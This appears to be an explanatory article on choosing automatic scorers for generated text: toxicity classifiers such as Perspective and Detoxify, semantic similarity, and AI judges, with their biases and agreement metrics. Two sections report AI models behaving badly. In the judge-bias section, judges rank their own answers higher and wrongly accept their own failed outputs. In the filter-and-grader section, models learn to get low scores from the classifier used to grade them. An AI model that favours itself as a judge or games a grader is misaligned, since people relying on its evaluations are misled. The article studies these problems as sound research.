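# Choosing an automatic scorer for each quality criterion: toxicity classifiers, semantic similarity and AI judges

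## Criteria, automatic scorers and how a scorer is tested

In automatic evaluation, a program scores machine-written text in place of a human reader. Developers use it to compare language models and to catch bad outputs before a user sees them. In *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat human judgement as the gold standard. But people are too slow and expensive to read everything, and a second panel of readers will not reproduce the first panel's scores exactly.

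Suppose a medicine leaflet says, "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Do not drink alcohol." An assistant summarises it as, "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Alcohol is fine." The summary contradicts the warning about alcohol, which could hurt somebody. But it is not toxic, because nothing in it is insulting or threatening, and its wording is very close to the leaflet's. Nine of the summary's eleven words appear in the leaflet, and they make up nine of the leaflet's twelve words. ROUGE-1, an old measure of word overlap, takes the harmonic mean of these two shares, which is 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

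Toxicity, similarity to another text and factual consistency (whether the source supports everything in the output) are *criteria*, meaning single qualities that a text can have or lack. A *scorer* is any automatic method that turns a text into a number or a verdict on a criterion. Several scorers can measure the same criterion. It is also easy to mistakenly use a scorer built for one criterion to judge another, for example by taking the 0.78 as a sign that the summary is faithful.

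Scorers also differ in which texts they require. A toxicity scorer needs only the output. A similarity scorer also needs a *reference*, a model answer that a person has usually written. A factual consistency scorer needs the *source*, the document on which the output should be based. LangCheck's *Metrics*, the manual page of a Python library that bundles such scorers, gives the rule of thumb that sources are inputs and references are outputs. The leaflet is a source, but a user can supply it as the reference and the scorer will still compute a score. Some scorers also need a *rubric*, a written statement of what the criterion means and how to assign each score.

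### Three families of scorer

Small trained classifiers are the oldest of the three families of scorer discussed here, and each measures one fixed criterion. A toxicity classifier is trained on comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. An entailment model is trained on pairs of texts to predict whether the second must be true if the first is. Both produce a score between 0 and 1, which takes little compute and is the same on every run. The training labels define the criterion, so a user who disagrees with the definition cannot reword it.

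Embedding models turn each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors. Lan and colleagues find this approach coarse because it misses some critical kinds of error and can give a low score to a good answer that differs from the few available references.

An AI judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The criterion is written in the prompt, so changing it takes a minute. A decision model, a recent offshoot, takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each without writing any text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared eight decision models with seven AI judges and found that a typical 2026 judge cost 37 times as much per verdict.

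LangCheck is an example of choosing a scorer for each criterion. By default, it downloads a different small model for each one.

| Criterion | Needed besides the output | Default local model | Default score | Score with a remote model instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | nothing | Detoxify | 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Semantic similarity | reference | all-mpnet-base-v2 | −1 to 1, usually 0 to 1 | typically from a cloud embedding service |
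| Factual consistency | source | UniEval-fact | 0 to 1 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

The last column matters because a cut-off depends on the type of output. When a user replaces the local toxicity model with an AI judge, LangCheck returns only a verdict instead of a graded score, so a cut-off such as 0.3 no longer means anything.

LangCheck's default consistency scorer also averages over sentences, so a harmless sentence can hide a dangerous one. It splits the output into sentences and asks UniEval-fact whether each one is consistent with the document. Each sentence's score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the summary's first sentence scored 0.98 and its second 0.04 (invented figures), the summary would score 0.51.

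### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

A judge's prompt contains the material, the criterion and the allowed verdicts. A typical prompt, from an earlier version of LangCheck, presents the source and the submission between markers, asks whether the submission is factually consistent with the source, defines three verdicts (fully, partially and not consistent) and tells the model to work step by step. A second request then extracts the verdict from the model's reasoning, and the library converts it to 1, 0.5 or 0. These verdicts do not distinguish a submission that contradicts the source from one unrelated to it, as the developers acknowledge in a code comment.

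With that prompt, the judge scores one output at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguish three set-ups. In direct assessment, the judge rates a single output on a numeric scale. In pairwise comparison, it sees two outputs and picks the better one. In rubric-based evaluation, it answers yes or no for each specific requirement on a list, and the score is the share of requirements the output meets. Pairwise comparison doesn't require the judge to decide what a "4" means, but it only ranks the outputs, so a bad summary still wins if the other is worse.

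The simplest way to read off a verdict is to take the word that the judge writes. The model computes more than that, though. Before it produces a word it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses these to build a graded score:

$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{\text{total probability of the tokens meaning yes}}{\text{total probability of the tokens meaning yes or no}}$$

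If "Yes" and "yes" together hold 0.60 of the probability and "No" holds 0.30, the score is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. On a numeric scale, the score can be the probability-weighted mean. If a judge puts 0.40 on a score of 3, 0.35 on 4 and 0.25 on 5, the most likely score is 3, but the mean is 3.85 because it includes the probability on the higher scores. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean consistently did better than the most likely score, and Liu, James and colleagues (2026) report in *JudgeMoE* that probability-weighted scores usually do better. The gain shrinks when the judge reasons in writing first, because nearly all the probability is on one token by the time it gives its verdict. Many commercial providers do not expose these probabilities.

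### Known biases of AI judges

Position bias is the best-known bias of AI judges. A judge comparing two answers may pick one partly because it came first (or second). Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs in both orders and measured how much the share of wins for one position differed from 0.5. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means one position won about 69% of the time with Qwen.

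Newer judges are generally less biased by the order of the answers. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts in every 100 than simply asking twice did for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 more for five judges from 2026. All eight decision models still showed the bias. Other recent judges may have it too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap, on a set of deliberately tricky pairs. The bias can be corrected by asking in both orders and either averaging the results or counting a disagreement as a tie.

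Answer length still affects some judges' verdicts, in a direction that depends on the model. Early judges tended to prefer the longer answer. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (below 0.011 throughout). But all five 2026 judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues turned against the better of two answers when it was padded, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most models leaned towards the longer response and only Claude Sonnet 4 towards the shorter. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the material, since measuring a correlation over ordinary answers is a different test from padding an answer on purpose.

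AI judges can also show self-preference, ranking their own answers higher than other judges do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question with the model names removed. A model may rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so they compared each answer's rank from its own model with its average rank from the other seven. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the names made the effect slightly smaller.

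Specific criteria do not remove a judge's bias toward its own outputs. Pombal and colleagues used requirements that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test, and most judges were still more likely to wrongly accept their own failed outputs than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to do so on the coding tests, but it judged 97% of those items correctly, so the ratio compares two small numbers. The bias was worst in pairwise comparison.

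It is debatable how much of this is preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model tends to fail as a judge on the same hard questions it failed as a writer, so a fair test has to check whether it favours its own wrong answer over an equally wrong one from a model of similar ability. The fixed-answer comparison does not fully settle this, because a judge that shares an answer's mistaken belief will rank that answer too high without recognising anything about its style. The cause hardly matters to someone using the ranking to pick a model, since the ranking is skewed either way and the advice in both cases is to use judges from other model families.

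### Measuring agreement with human labels

To test a scorer, an evaluator has people label a sample of outputs, runs the scorer on the same sample and compares the two sets of results. For example, if people label two of ten summaries as contradicting their source, the evaluator checks whether the scorer flags the same two.

| | People: contradicts | People: consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer flags it | 1 | 1 |
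| Scorer passes it | 1 | 7 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of good summaries that the scorer flags, here 1 in 8, or 12.5%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of bad summaries that it passes, here 1 in 2, or 50%. Its plain accuracy is 80%, the same as for a scorer that passes everything. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the shares of bad and good summaries that the scorer gets right. Here it is (50% + 87.5%)/2, or about 69%, compared with 50% for a scorer that passes everything.

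Chance-corrected measures deal with the same problem from another side. Cohen's κ compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the table $p_o$ is 0.80 and $p_e$ is 0.68, so κ is 0.375. κ is 0 for the scorer that passes everything. *Krippendorff's α* is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The two sets of labels differ on 2 of the 10 summaries, and two labels drawn at random from all twenty would differ with probability 0.337, so α is 1 − 0.2/0.337, or 0.41. α has the advantage of also handling more than two raters and ordered scales, on which confusing a 4 with a 5 should count for less than confusing a 1 with a 5. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

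The correction for chance can be large. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer pairs with expert preferences, Norman and colleagues found judges that matched people about 85% of the time but had a κ near 0.48. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, explains only part of it, because correcting 85% with their one-in-three baseline gives about 0.78. The 85% also excludes pairs that people called a tie, while κ apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. Agreement figures are comparable only if they cover the same items.

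Unlike error rates, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the evaluator puts the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher badness score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Suppose two bad outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad output scores higher in five of the six bad-good pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

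When the human labels are themselves scores, *rank correlation* measures whether the scorer puts texts in the same order as people do, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). If people rank four texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and the scorer ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8. Rank correlation ignores whether the scores are too high or too low overall. *Signed bias* is the average of the scorer's score minus the human score, and *mean absolute error* is the average size of that difference, ignoring its sign. If people give three texts 2, 3 and 4, a scorer that gives 3, 4 and 5 has a signed bias of +1 and a mean absolute error of 1, but its order is perfect and subtracting one point from each score corrects it. A scorer that gives 3, 2 and 4 has a signed bias of 0 and a smaller mean absolute error, 0.67, but subtracting a constant would not correct it because its errors go in both directions.

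*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities a scorer gives match its accuracy. If a scorer is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Solar Decide, one of the decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, had an average confidence of 90% but was right in 67% of cases. The usual summary measure, *expected calibration error*, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. For example, if five verdicts at 95% are all correct and three of five verdicts at 75% are correct, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.15 and the error is 0.10. The *Brier score* averages the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, so a 90% verdict scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong.

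### Reliability and validity

A scorer is *reliable* if it gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. It is *valid* if it measures what the evaluator means by the criterion. *LLJ Cards* (2026) takes the idea of validity from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to ask whether an index of democracy, for example, measures democracy. ROUGE-1 always gives the leaflet summary 0.78, so it is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of factual consistency.

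AI judges can fail in the same way. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of any judge but was also the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. Part of what it repeated was its bias toward one answer position. Taking several votes from one model does not help much either. When Yang and colleagues asked a small Qwen model once, three times and five times per item, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 47.5% to 48.2%, because the votes shared errors.

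A judge's validity on one test set also doesn't guarantee its validity on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by κ on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is correct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI judges have been adopted faster than their validity has been checked.

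Disagreement among human annotators limits how much their labels can show about a judge. In one data set that Yang and colleagues used, the annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.92 and the best judge reached 0.75, which left clear room to improve. In another, the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.56, and the best judge reached 0.62. A judge can't reasonably be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with each other, and a higher κ on the second data set would be little evidence that the judge was applying the criterion correctly.

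## Toxicity and the small classifiers trained to score it

Toxicity is, roughly, how abusive a text is towards its readers or the people it mentions. Most research takes its definition from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that has run a free comment-scoring service called Perspective API since 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. "You are an idiot" fits this definition, but "I think you have misread the report" does not, even if it annoys the recipient.

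*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines *hate speech* as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a race or religion, or at people for belonging to one. "You are an idiot" is toxic but is not hate speech, because it insults someone without reference to a protected group. Hate speech can also be free of rude words. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) quotes a sentence, written in the tone of a statistics textbook, that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

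Political researchers use the term *incivility* for rudeness in public debate, and some of them treat it as the same thing as toxicity. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024), for example, measures the incivility of American legislators' posts with a toxicity classifier. But polite language can also express intolerance, such as the view that the other party's voters should lose the vote. *Beyond Hate* (2026) therefore labels uncivil tone and intolerant content separately in a set of memes already labeled as hateful or not. Under the older labels, 91% of the religiously intolerant memes were hateful, but only 35% of the politically intolerant ones were. Incivility by itself matched those labels much less well than intolerance did.

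A text can also be harmful without being any of these. Suppose a patient asks about the tablets from the leaflet example, and the assistant replies, "Of course! A glass of wine with these is perfectly fine, and I hope you feel better soon." This answer is dangerous, but a toxicity classifier should still give it a low score because it is courteous.

### Reclaimed slurs, quotations and counterspeech

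Some harmless texts contain the same words as abusive ones. Members of an insulted group use reclaimed slurs about themselves, often proudly, and whether such a slur is toxic depends on who says it to whom. Somebody who writes "He called my sister vermin and I want to report him" is quoting abuse without abusing anyone. Counterspeech, which is a reply that challenges hate speech, often has to repeat some of it.

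Röttger and colleagues built 3,728 short test cases around such contrasts and used them in 2020 to test Perspective as a hate speech detector.

| Kind of text | Example | Correct verdict | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | a speaker proudly applies the slur to himself | not hateful | 28.4% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | not hateful | 15.6% |
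| Counterspeech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | not hateful | 18.4% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | not hateful | 3.8% |
| Praise of a group | "[group] are great." | not hateful | 54.0% |
| Direct threat | "I am going to shoot the next [group] I see." | hateful | 100.0% |

Perspective caught every direct threat but also flagged nearly every sentence that rejected one, which suggests it relied heavily on particular words. The percentages don't estimate its error rate on ordinary comments, because Röttger and colleagues wrote each harmless case as a small edit of a hateful one, making the set much harder to classify than a normal comment section.

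Classifiers that rely on particular words also miss hateful statements that don't contain them. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues ran five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of statements about minority groups in which the hateful ones rarely use slurs. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. On Civil Comments, a large set of reader comments with more explicit abuse, it missed 20.9%.

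The cut-off explains part of the gap. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUROC of 0.83 but an accuracy of only 62%, so it often scored hateful statements above harmless ones but still below the cut-off. A lower cut-off would have caught more hateful statements but also raised more false alarms. The machine-written text does not seem to be the main reason for the misses, because Perspective also missed 55% of the hateful examples in a set of real posts with implied stereotypes.

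### How developers build a toxicity classifier

The best-known open alternative to Perspective is Detoxify, which the content-moderation company Unitary released in 2020. LangCheck uses it by default. Detoxify and Perspective are built the same way.

Detoxify's training comments come from three public competitions that Jigsaw held between 2018 and 2020, with text from Wikipedia discussions and Civil Comments. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Perspective model for which Jigsaw used 38 million labelled records. The records came from comments that customers had sent to the service and that Jigsaw translated into more languages.

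People then label the comments. The model page for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* describes a scheme in which up to ten annotators rate each comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say. The share who call it toxic can serve as the training target. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if seven of ten annotators call a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% likelihood that a reader will find it toxic.

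A classifier's toxicity scores depend on who labels its training data. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* gave the same comments to three groups of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. A rater's group had a statistically significant effect on how they labeled identity-related comments. A toxicity score is therefore closer to a prediction of how one group of raters would judge the text than to a measurement of the text alone.

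Next comes an *encoder*, a neural network that turns a whole text into a list of numbers, $h$. Developers seldom train one from nothing. They take an encoder that has already learned general patterns of language from a great deal of text (BERT and RoBERTa, in Detoxify's case) and add a small final layer that turns $h$ into a score:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The formula converts any number to a score between 0 and 1, so if $w \cdot h + b$ is 0.85, the score is 0.70. Adding more final layers to the same encoder can produce separate scores for threats, insults and so on.

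*Fine-tuning* then adjusts the final layer and the encoder together, so that the scores move towards the labels. The usual penalty for a wrong score, and the one Lees and colleagues use, is the cross-entropy between the score $s$ and the target $y$:

$$L = -\big[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\big]$$

For a comment that seven of ten annotators called toxic, $y$ is 0.7 and the penalty is smallest, at 0.61, when $s$ is also 0.7. A score of 0.99 raises the penalty to 1.39. Training on shares therefore discourages scores that are closer to 0 or 1 than the annotators' share.

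Finally, the user picks a threshold and decides what happens to text that scores above it. Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments* describes a plugin for a newspaper comment system that rejects any comment with a Perspective score above 0.8, unless the newspaper changes the setting. Jigsaw itself advised against removing comments automatically without a human check.

These classifiers are fast and cheap. In load tests by Lees and colleagues, a version with 102 million parameters (far fewer than a modern language model) had a median response time of 45 milliseconds at a thousand requests a second on a single chip. The larger version that Jigsaw put into service took about 200 milliseconds. Detoxify runs on the user's own computer, with no fee per text.

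The scores are also repeatable if the user keeps the same version, which takes some care even with an open model. Unitary warns on its page that the copies of Detoxify on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from those in its own library.

These classifiers are also very good at predicting the kind of label they were trained on. Detoxify's first model had a mean AUROC of 0.986 on the 2018 competition data, against 0.989 for the winning entry, which combined many models. But the test labels came from the same scheme as the training labels, so the score shows only that Detoxify can predict how those annotators would label other Wikipedia comments, not that it can recognise toxicity in general.

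### What went wrong in research with Perspective

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other detectors and 18 were critiques. The other 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Any error in Perspective's scores could pass straight into the findings of those 140 papers.

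One weakness of Perspective is that it scores a short text with no information about the speaker, the target or the message it answers. A reclaimed slur gets the same score from a friend as from a stalker, and better training on isolated comments can't fix this because the text is identical in both cases. According to a 2023 study that the review cites, the service also used only the first 501 characters of each input, about 80 words, and the documentation did not mention this limit. An insult in the third paragraph of a chatbot's answer would probably not have affected the score.

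The scores are also harder to interpret than they look. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues argue that Perspective's scores do not correspond to agreement among annotators. This contradicts the usual reading, which a user quotes in a GitHub discussion of Detoxify, that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means eight in ten people would call it toxic. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and almost no real forum has such a high proportion.

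The difference can be large. Suppose a score of 0.7 did mean a 70% chance of toxicity in the half-toxic dataset, or odds of 7 to 3. In a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then gives odds of 7 to 57, or a chance of about 11%.

Researchers still have to decide what score makes a text toxic, and they have chosen different thresholds for different studies, often without reporting them. RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset for testing whether language models produce abuse, counts a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025) gives examples of uncivil climate tweets that score above 0.65. Other studies used 0.7. A comment with a Perspective score of 0.75 would be toxic by all of these standards, but the newspaper plugin would publish it.

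A threshold is easier to defend if someone has compared it with human judgement. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* did this for Detoxify and chose 0.82, which marked 0.8% of the legislators' tweets as uncivil. It reported that 47.1% of Democratic legislators and 32.6% of Republican ones had posted at least one uncivil tweet. A lower threshold would raise both percentages and could change the gap between the parties.

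Probably no threshold works for political incivility. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gervais, Dye and Chin, who compared Perspective scores for tweets by members of Congress with human labels of incivility and tried every cut-off. The best F1 was 0.33. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil) and recall (the share of uncivil tweets that the scorer flags). If both were 0.33, the classifier would miss two thirds of the uncivil tweets, and two thirds of its flags would be wrong. F1 also falls when uncivil text is rarer, so the figure does not carry over directly to other collections of text. Still, it is a poor result for a tool that many researchers used to detect political incivility.

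Jigsaw's definition of toxicity may be part of the trouble. The climate study used Perspective because Jigsaw defines toxicity by its tendency to drive people out of a discussion, which was the effect of incivility the study was meant to capture. In a field experiment cited in the review, however, users spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. Both effects can occur at once, since a post that drives away one reader can hold another's attention. If so, how likely a comment is to make someone leave depends on the reader as well as the text.

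The best-known bias concerns identity terms. Jigsaw's own researchers reported in 2018 that early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Words like "gay" appeared disproportionately in attacks in the training comments, so the classifier learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

A single accuracy figure can hide bias against comments that mention a particular group, so Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed separate measures for each group. One of them is an AUROC computed on harmless comments that mention the group and toxic comments that don't. At 0.5, the classifier separates the two no better than chance. Lees and colleagues used this measure to test the 2022 model on artificial sentences. Most results were above 0.7,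 but those for the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" were 0.5 or less.

The errors also differ between dialects and languages. Perspective flags African-American English as toxic too often, and studies in the review found that it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders can't explain these differences because Jigsaw has not documented who the annotators were.

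Perspective is not unusually bad for a toxicity classifier. Jigsaw published far more about it than competitors did about theirs, so critics had more to examine. In the 2025 audit, Perspective had an AUROC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, level with Amazon's service, while Google's separate text-moderation service scored 0.67. That Google service also flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

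### The rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts

The classifier behind Perspective also changed over time, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects by rescoring old texts with the service.

Pozzobon and colleagues started with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale in 2020, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. A tester gives the prompt to a language model and scores what the model writes next. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the whole dataset without changing the text.

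| | Published scores (2020) | Rescored (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5 ("toxic") | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences from 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Full sentences below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall in toxic prompts, although the counts in their table work out to 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The newer scores may well be better, since Jigsaw retrained the classifier partly to remove known biases, but scores from 2020 and 2023 aren't directly comparable.

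Public rankings often compared toxicity scores from different versions of Perspective. One example is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark that then covered 37 models. In its toxicity test, each model continued 1,000 of the prompts five times, and HELM scored the continuations when it added the model. Models added earlier therefore kept scores from an earlier version of Perspective.

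When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023, the models' ranking changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% toxic continuations to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. Only 13 models' scores on this measure changed, but the scores were so close together that there were 24 changes of rank. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B stayed at 9.6% and still dropped two places. The least toxic models hardly moved, so a developer looking for one of the safest would have had much the same choices. Rankings in the middle and bottom of the table were less reliable, even though HELM had been running for only about six months.

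The same problem affected research on making models less toxic. UDDIA, a method for doing this, had appeared only a few months earlier. Its developers took the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averaged these scores over the prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts, the average fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. UDDIA's developers had copied the figures for competing methods from a 2021 paper, and after everything was rescored with one version, UDDIA compared less well with those methods than before.

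An update to a toxicity classifier may change the scores it gives to the same text. Researchers can guard against this by publishing the generated texts with the date of scoring, and by rescoring older texts before any comparison. Benchmark maintainers can also keep a fixed control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the older results are out of date.

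### One classifier as both filter and grader

Google and DeepMind report removing training text that Perspective flagged. Researchers then used the same classifier, often through RealToxicityPrompts or HELM, to test how toxic the finished models were.

Suppose a developer filters training data with a classifier that wrongly flags harmless posts in African-American English and misses politely worded racism. The filter deletes the harmless posts and keeps the racist ones. A model trained on the remaining data will seldom write African-American English and may pick up some of the racism. If the developer then scores the model's outputs with the same classifier, it will find little of the dialect to flag and will miss the polite racism again. Both errors therefore help the model get an excellent toxicity score.

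In a third use, some researchers labelled training data with Perspective for methods that steer a model away from toxic text, then measured the improvement with Perspective too. Such a result shows that the model has learned to get low scores from this classifier. The model may also have become less abusive, but this test can't show whether it has.

The mechanism is convincing, but nobody knows how large the effect is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that their account rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search. The practical solution is to grade with something that wasn't used in the filtering, preferably human labels. Detoxify is only a partial substitute because its training labels come from Jigsaw, so it likely shares some of Perspective's errors.

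### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026, and it offers no help with moving to another service.

After that date, nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with Perspective or score a new text with it, but an archive of its scores will remain. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, Civil Comments and HateCheck, and published the results. The archive contains six scores and an identifier for each text but not the text itself, which users have to get from the original dataset. Perspective never had public version numbers, so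 the time of each query is the closest substitute.

A developer can use the archive to run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive doesn't cover older studies whose texts are not among its 77 datasets, and it doesn't include scores from earlier versions of Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues recommend it only for historical comparison. They have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines.

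Detoxify is the closest replacement for Perspective that a user can download and keep. Its multilingual model covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Unitary warns that a comment containing swear words is likely to score as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, even in a self-deprecating joke. Users switching from Perspective will also have to set a new threshold, because a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in both.

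OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. But the model name that users call always points to the latest version, so scores can shift without warning, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that a user can download and keep at a fixed version. They take the definition of harmful content from a written policy in the prompt, so a user can state that reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse are acceptable. Two teams with different policies will get different labels from the same model, and their results are comparable only if both publish the policy along with the model version.

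## AI judges compared with toxicity classifiers

On short English sentences, AI judges built on 2026 models rate toxicity more accurately than Detoxify or Perspective. There is less evidence for other languages. A classifier trained on plenty of good labels for one fixed definition can still do better than a judge.

### A test on 521 sentences

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested toxicity classifiers and AI judges against the same human ratings. They had the language model Grok 4.1 write 600 sentences of varying toxicity and recruited people online to rate them from 1 (not at all toxic) to 7 (very toxic). They set aside 79 sentences as a pool of examples for the judges' prompts and tested the scorers on the other 521. Fifteen people rated each sentence, and the researchers treated the average rating as the correct score.

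Each judge combined one of ten models (among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), one of three prompts and one of four numerical scales, giving 120 designs. The shortest prompt contained little more than the task and the scale. The medium-length one described both ends of the scale and included three examples. The longest described every point on the scale and added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. The scales ran from 1 to 7, from −3 to 3, from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted all scores to the 1–7 scale.

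They repeated the test for sentiment (how positive or negative a sentence is) with 501 sentences and ten raters for each. This time they compared the judges with VADER and TextBlob, two older tools that use word lists and rules.

| Criterion | Scorer | Size of bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | AI judges (average of 120 designs) | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Toxicity | Perspective | 0.82 | 0.97 |
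| Toxicity | Detoxify | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | AI judges (average of 120 designs) | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Sentiment | VADER | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| Sentiment | TextBlob | 0.02 | 1.46 |

Both toxicity classifiers rated the sentences as less toxic than people did. Even the most biased of the 120 judges had a bias of only 0.76 points, slightly less than Perspective's. The judges' advantage is smaller on individual sentences, where Perspective's mean absolute error was only 1.6 times theirs, although its bias was about five times theirs. The error column matters more than bias, because TextBlob had almost no bias but missed the human rating by about 1.5 points on a typical sentence.

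### Converting a probability into a severity rating

Part of the gap probably comes from the conversion. Detoxify and Perspective give scores from 0 to 1, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled to match the raters' scale. With a straight-line conversion, a score $s$ becomes a rating $r$:

$$r = 1 + 6s$$

A score of 0.5 therefore becomes a 4. But a classifier's score is closer to the probability that a reader will find the text toxic at all, while the raters judged how toxic it was. One example in the judges' prompts, a sentence calling southerners too slow and polite to get things done, has a rating of 4. If two in ten readers would call that sentence toxic, a classifier that predicted this share perfectly would give it 0.2. That converts to 2.2, so the comparison would record an error of 1.8 points.

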